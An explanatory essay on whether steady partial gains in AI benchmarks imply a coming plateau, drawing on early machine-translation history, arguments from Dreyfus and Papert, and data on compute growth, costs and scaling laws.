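# Do Partial Breakthroughs Imply a Plateau? The 20, 40, 60, 80 Percent Pattern in AI Progress

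## The pattern and the argument that it ends in a plateau

Progress on a problem in artificial intelligence (AI) often comes in steps. Every so often, researchers find a new method or greatly improve an old one, and machines handle noticeably more cases correctly. Suppose the task is to translate 1,000 sentences from Russian into English. The first program gets 200 right, and its successors get 400, then 600, then 800. (Real records are less tidy.) People disagree about what comes next. Some expect a new method to handle the remaining 200 sentences all at once. Others expect progress to stall, because every program so far has failed on those 200.

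The *share solved* is the percentage of a fixed set of cases that a system handles correctly, and the *remainder* is the percentage still unsolved. A *breakthrough* is a new method, or a large improvement to an existing one, that visibly raises the share solved. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A percentage score on a benchmark doesn't show how hard the items are. To account for difficulty, researchers can measure a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

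### The argument in steps

The case for a stall, written out with its premises, runs like this:

1. Each breakthrough so far has solved about the same share of the cases.
2. Those breakthroughs solved the easy cases first, so the remainder consists of harder ones.
3. Solving the remainder takes far more effort per case than solving the rest did.
4. Nobody will supply that much effort.
5. Therefore progress will stall short of the whole.

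Premises 1 to 4 are all empirical. The premise that the steps were equal is the easiest to check, since the scores are on record, but it is also the least important, because if the other three hold, the stall follows whatever the size of the earlier steps. The equal steps may even be evidence against the conclusion. If the easy cases went first, the cases between 60 and 80 percent were already harder than those between 20 and 40, and researchers solved them anyway. Someone making the same argument at 40 percent would have predicted a stall there. A defender therefore needs to explain why difficulty that researchers have overcome several times should stop them now.

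The claim that the easy cases went first needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on which cases AI has already solved. If "hard" only means "not yet solved", premise 2 is true by definition and can't support a forecast. The claim about effort depends on the method, because cases that take a prohibitive amount of work with one technique can take little with another. The claim about whether anyone will pay is a forecast about budgets and prices, and both can change a good deal in ten years.

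The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Premise 3 is usually a judgement about existing methods. The stall follows only if nobody finds a method that makes the remainder practical, an assumption that is easy to leave unstated.

### Three meanings of "plateau"

The conclusion is ambiguous as well. People use the word "plateau" for at least three outcomes:

- **Progress stops.** Ten years later the best program still gets about 800 sentences right, although work has continued throughout.
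- **Progress slows.** The next programs get 850, 880 and 895, each after a longer wait.
- **The system stays useless until researchers solve the last part.** A program gets 950 sentences right and no client will take its output, because nobody can tell which 50 are wrong.

Strictly, a plateau is a long period in which the share of cases solved hardly rises although work continues, while a *slowdown* is a fall in the rate of progress that does not end it. Claims that progress will slow, that it will stop, and that the system will be useless each need different evidence. Progress slows if the remaining cases take more effort to solve and effort does not grow to match. It stops only if people stop working on the problem or no one can find a method that solves the remaining cases. Whether a system is useless depends on its users and how failures affect them, so it can remain useless while the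 share solved is rising fast.

### Bar-Hillel on machine translation

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who visited almost all the major American machine-translation groups in the autumn of 1958, made the argument early and very clearly. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) tried to explain why so many of the people he met believed that a working system was very close. They had solved a large number of problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make good sense of the output. But the problems they had solved were "indeed many but just the simplest ones". The "few" that remained (the quotation marks are his) were very hard, so they could still be most of the work.

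His pessimism did not depend on premise 4. He estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working full-time on machine translation at the end of 1958, at a cost of about three million dollars that year, up from not much more than three people and ten thousand dollars in 1952. Funding had grown roughly three-hundredfold in six years. He argued instead that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", a claim that later methods would test. The remark about simple and hard problems implies only a slowdown, so he needed this much stronger claim, a supposed proof of impossibility, to conclude that progress would stop.

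Bar-Hillel thought partial systems could be useful. He proposed that a machine produce a draft and a human editor correct it, and he thought commercial centres working this way had a serious chance of being set up. He also saw that different tasks are hard for machines and for people. A typist who barely knows Russian can tell at a glance whether a dot ends a sentence or serves another purpose, while a program of the time might need a complex and costly routine to decide. It made sense to leave such cases to the typist, so the "last part" of the problem became a question of how to divide the work sensibly between people and machines.

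Bar-Hillel did describe one way a high score could be worse than a low one. Some groups wanted to settle for smooth, complete translations that were not certain to be correct. "95%" had become a slogan in the field, though he asked readers not to take the figure literally. A reader of fluent text has few clues to which 5 percent is wrong, and might act on a mistranslation. He preferred rough output that gave the editor several renderings wherever the machine could not determine the right one. On his account, the value of a system that solves 95 percent depends heavily on whether its failures are visible, and the percentage solved does not show that.

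### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus generalized this history into an argument against AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He quoted Bar-Hillel's passage on translation as the model case. Another example was Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, whose success with simple theorems led Gelernter to predict in 1960, wrongly, that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do.

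Bar-Hillel himself described what Dreyfus, crediting him, later called the "first-step fallacy". In a talk quoted in Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to regard the remaining steps as a technical exercise. He thought the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little is "very much smaller than the next step", which is doing it well.

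Dreyfus thought this too generous. Bar-Hillel accepted that the first step leads in the right direction and warned only that the remaining steps are much harder. Dreyfus wanted a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would ever reach the goal. In the 1965 paper, he gave the example of a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, who can report progress all the way up. This objection differs from the plateau argument because Dreyfus rejected the scale on which anyone could call the climber 80 percent of the way there. Someone applying it to a benchmark would accept that the system answered those items but dispute the assumption that they represent the ability people care about.

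Neither version proves that progress will stop. Even if early success is poor evidence of eventual success, that does not make it evidence of eventual failure. Dreyfus's 1965 paper contains a small counterexample. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, or 73 percent, using trial-and-error search guided by rules of thumb. Hao Wang then wrote a program that used no rules of thumb and proved all 52 in less than five minutes. This is consistent with Dreyfus's theory, since he counted formal logic among the few areas in which computers could succeed, but it weakens any inference from a partial score alone.

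Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pressed this point in a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that Dreyfus's most serious mistake was to treat the failure of one particular algorithm as a sign that the problem was unsolvable. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus answered that his sentence had correctly described the state of the art at the time. That seems fair, but he had also used it as evidence of a limit that programs could not pass, and it was poor evidence for that.

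Papert also distinguished four kinds of barrier, which bear on premises 3 and 4. Some tasks are beyond any finite machine, some are beyond present theory, some need more money than anyone has provided, and some need more talented people than the field has. Only the first kind of barrier is permanent. His example of an economic barrier was the print reader, a machine that turns printed text into computer input. Dreyfus had cited its slow arrival as a sign of trouble. Papert replied that building one was straightforward in principle, and that the difficulty was reading a word more cheaply than a human typist could. The effort that premise 4 says nobody will supply was in this case an expense, which fell as computers became cheaper, and by 1968 several dozen models were on sale.

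Papert was defending his own field, so his claim that there was "no stagnation" in it deserves somewhat less weight. But he explained well why an outsider might see a plateau where there is none. The first aviation researchers built and flew whole aeroplanes, so anyone could see their progress. In a mature field, researchers work on alloys and equations, and an observer who counts finished machines will think the work has stalled.

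### The ninety-ninety rule

Software developers have their own version of the argument, a joke that the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the remaining 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. Programmers credit it to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, and Jon Bentley popularized it in his September 1985 column in *Communications of the ACM*. More recently, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described a similar "march of nines" for self-driving cars.

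Taken literally, the rule implies that each of the last ten percentage points takes nine times as long as each earlier one, and that the project still finishes, after 1.8 times the planned period. Progress slows severely near the end but does not plateau. The joke is about schedules and doesn't support the idea that people abandon projects at 90 percent.

### The counterargument: how large is the problem?

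One reply to the plateau argument is that a single breakthrough can solve most of a problem. An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows the strengths and weaknesses of this reply. The user rwallace had written a post titled *The Curve of Capability: Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. ("Foom" is forum slang for an explosive rise in an AI system's abilities.) In it, rwallace argued that each doubling of resources tends to produce the same gain in capability, in chess programs as in rockets, so sudden leaps should be very rare. rwallace expected steady improvement, not a stall.

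A commenter, JoshuaZ, objected that better algorithms can matter far more than better hardware. When mathematicians published a 129-digit number as a factoring challenge, the classic estimate for factoring it was about 10^15 years. It was factored far sooner than improving hardware alone would have allowed, because people found much faster factoring algorithms. rwallace replied by citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part used to take. If the new algorithm handles a task that makes up 5 percent of the total problem, even an infinite speed-up improves the whole by only about 5 percent.

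Another user, Jordan, answered that many breakthroughs had solved the major part of a problem, and that applied mathematics, Jordan's own field, was full of them. rwallace replied, "Yeah, but it's fractal," and argued that every problem solved this way was a 5 percent subgoal of a bigger one. A further comment called this a way to automate a moving goalpost. One can always invent a problem B that makes a complete solution of problem A look small, even though A is still solved.

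The two sides measure progress against different totals. Jordan holds the problem fixed, and on a fixed problem a breakthrough can plainly solve most of what remains. If progress is measured against the larger problem instead, any success can be made to look small, and the claim could then fit every possible outcome. rwallace saw this danger and said the claim would be refuted by a practical proof that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Almost nobody expects such a proof, so this is a very weak test. A third user, magfrump, offered a better reading, in which an AI system has to work through an expanding series of subgoals and the series itself limits the system's speed. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds will vary from one problem to another.

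Some real problems grow in this way. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes tasks whose full size people discover only as they solve parts of them. A driverless car must be able to keep to its lane before its makers can send it out to learn about windblown rubbish, and it must cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet many fire crews. Few developers foresaw that pedestrians would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that a car would drive into wet concrete. Some of the essay's judgements about self-driving and language models are now out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

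Suppose the program in the translation example gets 800 of 1,000 sentences right. Its users then find 3,000 more sentences, of kinds nobody had thought to include, and the program gets them all wrong. The share solved drops from 80 percent to 20, although the program has not changed. This cannot happen with a benchmark, because its items are fixed in advance. If a benchmark score stalls at 80 percent, the cause has to lie in the items, the methods or the effort. But work on an open-ended task such as driving can seem to stall for years just because people keep finding new cases to handle.

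## What equal steps imply about effort and time

The scores 20, 40, 60 and 80 show no slowdown. Each step adds 20 percentage points, and a fifth step of the same size would reach 100 percent. Concluding that progress is slowing requires other information, such as the effort each step took or the time between steps.

### Two rules for the size of the next step

The steps are equal if each breakthrough solves a fixed share of the whole problem. If each breakthrough instead solves a fixed share r of what remains, it leaves a fraction 1 − r of that remainder unsolved, so the total share solved after n steps is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With r = 0.2, the totals after the first four steps are 20, 36, 48.8 and 59 percent. It takes 14 steps to pass 95 percent and 21 to pass 99, and no number of steps reaches 100.

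| Step | Share solved, fixed share of the whole | Part of the remainder this removes | Share solved, fixed share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 59% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 67.2% |

A record of 20, 40, 60, 80 doesn't fit the second rule, though people who expect a long, slow finish often have something like that rule in mind. The steps grew as a share of what remained, from a fifth for the first step to half for the step from 60 to 80.

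Whether later progress counts as a slowdown also depends on the measure. If the next program raises the score from 80 to 90 percent, the gain is half the previous one, but the program has still removed half of the remaining errors, as its predecessor did. An editor who has to correct every wrong sentence will care about the errors, which fall from 200 to 100 in a batch of 1,000 sentences. A client who pays for each correct sentence gets 900 instead of 800, a smaller improvement than any of the earlier ones.

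### Adding effort

Now suppose each step takes twice as much effort as the last, because the remaining cases are harder. Effort here means the money, researchers' time and *compute* (the amount of calculation that computers do) that go into the work. If the first step takes 1 unit of effort, the five steps take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, for a total of 31. The final fifth of the problem takes 16 of those units, slightly more than the 15 for the first four-fifths combined.

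With a constant budget of one unit a year, the waits double as well. The field reaches 80 percent after 15 years and needs another 16 to reach 100 percent. An observer in year 25 would see ten years without any gain and could fairly call it a plateau. But if the budget also doubles every year, each step takes one year and the field finishes after five, even though the scores and the effort each step requires are the same.

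If each step takes ten times as much effort as the last, rather than twice as much, the final step takes 90 percent of all the effort. If the first step takes a year, the fourth would take a thousand years on a constant budget. With a budget that doubles yearly, the five steps would take about 1, 2.6, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.3 years. The waits stop growing because a budget that doubles every year becomes ten times as large every 3.3 years.

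In general, if each step takes c times as much effort as the last and yearly effort grows g-fold, the wait between steps settles near log c / log g years. Rising requirements therefore don't produce a plateau by themselves, even if each step takes ten times the effort of the last. A plateau occurs only if the effort required keeps pulling further ahead of the effort supplied, either because requirements rise by ever larger factors or because the growth of effort fades. The premise that nobody will supply the effort is a claim about how these two growth rates compare.

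Chess programs are a long-running example of this kind of race. A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the programs' Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 100 points ahead should win 64 percent of the time. Ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. The post used this to question whether machine intelligence could explode. The same trend is equally a problem for the plateau argument, because ratings kept rising steadily even though each gain needed several times the inputs of the one before.

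In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made similar estimates for language models, using OpenAI's published charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Giving a model 100 times as much compute to reason with before it answers raises its score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. The same rise would take about 10,000 times as much training compute with *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its correct answers. If the rise is divided into three equal steps of 20 points, each step multiplies the compute needed by about 4.6 for reasoning and 21.5 for RL training. These factors hold only for the middle of the scale. Ord presumes that the straight lines on the charts are part of a longer S-curve, and notes that with some models and benchmarks the gains from longer reasoning flatten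 out below 80 percent.

### How fast the inputs have grown

Inputs to AI have grown much faster than the doubling in the example. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. The recent trend is less certain because figures for closed models after early 2025 are scarce. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, partly because chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49 percent a year since 2023.

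The same dashboard tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. As in chess, the score has risen by equal amounts while the inputs have grown by multiples.

Measures of raw compute leave out gains in efficiency. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one model needed about 43 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach 27 percent in April 2025. A newer model needed about 5 million that December, at a third of the price. If costs fell five- to tenfold a year, a step ten times as expensive as the last would become affordable on an unchanged budget in 12 to 17 months.

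That is probably too optimistic for a step nobody has taken yet, because the estimate covers capabilities that some model already had. Part of the fall comes from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) adds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, so a chart of top scores can mislead readers about how much performance a dollar buys.

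### Chips, power and money

No input can grow fivefold a year indefinitely. The leading companies increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that source of growth will run out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80 percent within five years. Soon after that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

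The supply of AI computing power is already growing more slowly than it was. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027.

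The table uses the formula above to give the wait for a step that needs ten times the compute of the last one. The growth rates come from these figures, and the calculation assumes algorithms don't improve.

| Yearly growth in compute | What has grown at this rate | Wait for a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | The largest training runs since 2020 | 1.4 years |
| 4× | OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025 | 1.7 years |
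| 3× | The world's stock of AI compute in 2025 | 2.1 years |
| 2.5× | AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5 years |
| 1.49× | Chip performance per dollar (spending held flat) | 5.8 years |

If spending stopped growing, the waits between steps would become about four times as long as they have been for the largest training runs. People living through such a severe slowdown might well call it a plateau, but progress would continue.

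Construction times could slow growth to the rates lower in this table. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that investors will wait for results from each stage of scaling before paying for the next, and that each stage takes longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of delay, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030 to around 2035.

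Epoch AI concedes that the effect may be smaller because builders can hurry. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A year later, the slowdown had not reached the leading companies. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Money is the limit that people mention most often. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the big cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in the year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. By June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by the five largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow or draw on savings, and lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced almost $50 billion of debt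 behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the equipment, had promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders supplied $4.5 billion of the debt without that promise, at 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75 percent.

Financing therefore looks unlikely to stop the growth in the near term, but the end of the decade is less certain. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of that total, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if investment more than doubled every year, which would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. It still sees no reason to expect a "wall" around 2029, because even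 flat investment would keep adding chips for years.

### Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord wrote in February that he expected a bit of slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that developers have three ways to turn compute into capability, and that all of them are becoming too expensive.

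The oldest is *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Ord thinks adding compute here already produces fewer practical gains. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This follows the fixed-share-of-the-remainder rule, but at fivefold growth in compute a year, each halving would take about eight and a half years. This error measures how badly a model predicts text, not the share of tasks it fails. The supply of text is also limited. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, calculates that a very large model trained in 2026 could use 400 trillion tokens, more than the estimated 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers can partly make up for the shortage by using the same text several times.

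Early gains from reinforcement learning (RL) added little to the cost of training only because developers started with almost no RL compute. When OpenAI multiplied its RL compute by about ten between two models, the total cost of training may have risen by only a tenth, according to Ord's illustrative figures. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the total training compute if it had to come from RL alone.

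That leaves *inference*, the compute a model uses each time it answers. Longer reasoning works well, but it adds to the cost of every use. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, and describes this as a gain that developers can't repeat until there are many more chips.

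Ord does not predict a plateau. He expects companies to keep scaling in all three ways, with compute perhaps half as important to progress as it has been. He also allows that new kinds of scaling may arrive in time, which would make the long-run trend a stack of S-curves.

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that the gains from RL come largely through longer and more expensive reasoning, but disputes that the expense will last, because the cost of a given capability falls fast. It also considers the figure of 10,000 poorly supported. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and better algorithms can change the slope substantially. In one comparison, at much smaller scales, a newer training method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same proportional increase in compute.

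Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model that does a two-day job will use more compute than one that does a two-hour job, just as a human contractor would charge more. The gains become unsustainable only if the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same job. Redwood Research suspects that such a rise was not the main source of progress in 2025, but its graphs use invented data for illustration. A commenter suggested testing whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete. Ord had looked at this with data from METR, an organisation that measures time horizons, and by his own account found only weak evidence of a noisy trend. The public data can't yet settle this question, which is the most important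 disagreement between Ord and Redwood Research.

Another commenter suggested that exponentially growing costs may be affordable because the models' value also grows exponentially. OpenAI had published graphs in which its compute and revenue both tripled every year. Ord doubted that the added compute caused the revenue growth, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. But companies can keep up with rising costs as long as the revenue arrives, whatever its cause, and in 2026 a great deal did. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It also points out that an industry tripling every year would reach the size of the present world economy in about six years, so this growth has to slow unless AI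 transforms the economy first.

Ord's date is 2027, so the straight line in the capabilities index up to November 2026 neither confirms nor refutes him. The financial evidence has weakened his case since February, because companies can pay for more scaling than their revenues then suggested. His point about what the benchmarks miss is harder to answer. RL works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, and developers train hardest on the skills they care about. Progress in other kinds of work could therefore start to slow while the index is still rising.

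### Counting only breakthroughs

All of this assumes someone measures the size of each gain. In ordinary discussion, people often count breakthroughs instead, and a count can hide a real plateau.

Suppose that a field's first discovery solves 40 percent of the cases and that each later one adds half as much as the last: 20 points, then 10, then 5. Suppose also that the wait for each discovery shrinks, from 12 months for the first to 6, 4, 3 and so on. Researchers then make one discovery in the first year, two in the second and seven in the third. The share of cases solved is 40 percent after one year, 70 after two and 79.9 after three, and it will never pass 80 even though discoveries are speeding up.

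If only a gain of five points or more counts as a breakthrough, the count stops at four, early in the third year, and the change is obvious. But people rarely set a threshold in advance. They call whichever recent advance is most important a breakthrough, so the threshold drops as the gains shrink. When each gain is half the last, this is easy to notice after a few rounds. If each gain were 95 percent of the last, the tenth would be 37 percent smaller than the first, and few people would have noticed the threshold dropping.

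Record-keeping can also produce equal steps. If a historian marks a breakthrough each time the best score passes another multiple of 20, the steps will be 20, 40, 60 and 80 no matter how fast progress was. A slowdown would then show only in the dates, which people usually leave out when they describe the pattern.

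## Why the unsolved cases tend to be the hardest

Systems usually solve the easy cases first, and this would happen even if there were nothing special about the ones that remain. A system solves the cases within its ability and fails mostly on those beyond it, so the unsolved cases are harder on average than the full set.

Suppose the 1,000 sentences in the translation example are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. Once a program gets the easiest 200 right, the average difficulty of the rest is 60, and once it gets the easiest 800 right, that average is 90. Forecasting a stall requires knowing how much harder the remaining cases are and how fast ability is growing.

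### Ability and the difficulty distribution

In a simple model, every case has a difficulty and every system has an ability, both on the same scale. A system solves the cases whose difficulty is below its ability. The *difficulty distribution* describes how many cases there are at each level of difficulty, so the share solved is the fraction of the distribution below the system's ability.

A natural first guess is that difficulty follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most cases near the middle and few very easy or very hard. Distance from the average is measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of cases lie within one.

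| Share solved | Ability required, in standard deviations from the average case | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.33 | |
| 20% | −0.84 | 1.48 |
| 40% | −0.25 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.48 |

Each 20-point step between 20 and 80 percent takes 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations of ability, while the 19-point step from 80 to 99 percent takes about 1.5. If ability grows by half a standard deviation a year, the score takes three years to climb from 1 to 20 percent, about three and a half to get from 20 to 80, and another three to reach 99. Steady growth in ability therefore gives a slow start, a fast middle and a slow end. The slow start gets less attention than the slow end, probably because few people follow a system that solves only 3 percent of cases.

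In this model, a fifth advance as large as the fourth would raise the score from 80 to 92 percent, and two more equal advances would take it to 98 and then 99.5. The three advances would remove 62, 71 and 79 percent of the errors remaining at the time, but progress would seem to be fading because the score would rise by only 12, 5 and 2 points. A normal distribution slows the score's rise near the end, but it doesn't produce a plateau unless ability stops growing.

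Real systems sometimes fail easy cases and solve hard ones, so their cut-off is less sharp. Researchers handle this with *item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates abilities and difficulties together from a record of who solved what. In its simplest version, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the system's ability and d is the case's difficulty. The chance is 50 percent when the two are equal and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher.

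Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used this method to estimate the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 language models of very different sizes up to 32 times on each item. The difficulties often fell into clusters with gaps between them. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics benchmarks, which have 30 problems each, the five largest gaps between problems adjacent in difficulty add up to about half of the difficulty range. Small tests are bound to have gaps, but even HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, has one that covers a sixth of its range.

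If a system improves only on cases whose difficulty falls inside such a gap, its score doesn't move. Sun and colleagues prove that in the worst case no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement. Some apparent plateaus may therefore come from gaps in a test's range of difficulty. But the proof concerns improvements confined to the gap. By the formula above, a general rise in ability increases the chance of solving every item, so it should still raise the score a little.

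### Rare cases and shared causes

The last cases take much longer to solve if the difficulty distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that cases become rarer only slowly as difficulty increases. Suppose each of the last 200 sentences depends on a different rare idiom. Learning one idiom doesn't help with the next, so the program has to learn them one at a time.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of learning under these conditions. It treats a task as a long list of independent patterns, in which the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^−s, where s is greater than 1. The model learns common patterns first, so at any point it has learned the patterns up to some rank k and almost none beyond it. The remaining error is the combined frequency of the patterns past that rank, which shrinks in proportion to k^−(s − 1).

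A model can't learn a pattern that its training data doesn't contain, and rarer patterns take more data to find. With D examples, the error ends up falling as D^−(s − 1)/s. Halving the error takes four times as much data if s is 2, eight times as much if s is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much if s is 1.1. Even when s is 1.5, raising accuracy from 80 percent to 90, 95 and 97.5 would take 8, 64 and then 512 times the original data. Progress never stops in this theory, but further gains can require an impractical amount of data. The theory depends heavily on the assumption that the patterns are independent. If rare cases resemble one another, learning a few of them helps with the rest.

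Many of the remaining cases can also be equally hard and become solvable together. Suppose 150 of the last 200 sentences fail because the program reads one sentence at a time and can't determine what "it" refers to. Years of work on vocabulary might leave the score near 80 percent, but a program that reads the whole page would raise it to 95.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains a possible example. It tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, on 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expenses claim. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6 percent of them, though it scored 54.8 percent when partial work counted. The agents failed most often where they had to infer unstated information, keep track of many items or reconcile conflicting sources. Each of these demands appears in roughly 40 tasks, so an improvement in how agents keep track of information might help with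 many tasks at once. But the tasks average 2.7 such demands each, so an agent that overcomes one may still fail on another.

The same test gives a reason to doubt that the number of tokens needed per point rises steeply only near the end. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13 to 14 percent of the tasks with about 37,000 tokens per task, or less than 3,000 per percentage point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 completed 18 and 20.5 percent, and each extra point took them roughly 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. That is about a tenfold increase with four-fifths of the test still unsolved, though the tasks' difficulty may explain only part of it because the models come from different companies.

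### What it costs to halve the error

The best-known evidence of rising costs comes from *scaling laws*, formulas for how a language model's error falls as developers train it with more compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α

Here L is the loss, the model's error in predicting text, and C is the compute. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls. Halving the part above the floor takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, and so does each further halving. The formula is an empirical fit over a limited range, so it may not hold far outside it.

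Ord's figure of a million times the compute for each halving of the loss comes from the first of the original scaling-law charts. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he notes that the loss on that chart falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. This fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.05 and no floor on the loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports newer exponents, and the table shows how much more compute each one implies for a halving.

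| Curve fitted to the same set of training runs | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| One power law, no floor | 0.044 | about 7 million times |
| One power law above a floor | 0.065 | about 43,000 times |
| Two-part curve, smaller runs | 0.115 | about 400 times |
| Two-part curve, larger runs | 0.032 | about 2.6 billion times |

The results depend heavily on the choice of curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found the same problem in six models of different sizes, where leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Doubling the exponent from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the increase in scale needed for a halving from a millionfold to a thousandfold. If the two-part curve is right, returns at large scale are worse than the old graph suggested.

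However, a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in the share of tasks solved. The difficulty model shows how compute and scores might be related. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability, and the share of cases above a given difficulty falls by a fixed fraction with each added unit of difficulty. Then the share of unsolved cases shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent that depends on both the task and the training method.

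Measured directly, failure rates on tasks fall much faster with added compute than loss does. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output on over 6,000 tasks from American occupations. The raters had experience in the relevant job, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the failure rate of leading models fell at a pace that would halve it every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, so each halving corresponds to a 35- to 90-fold increase in compute.

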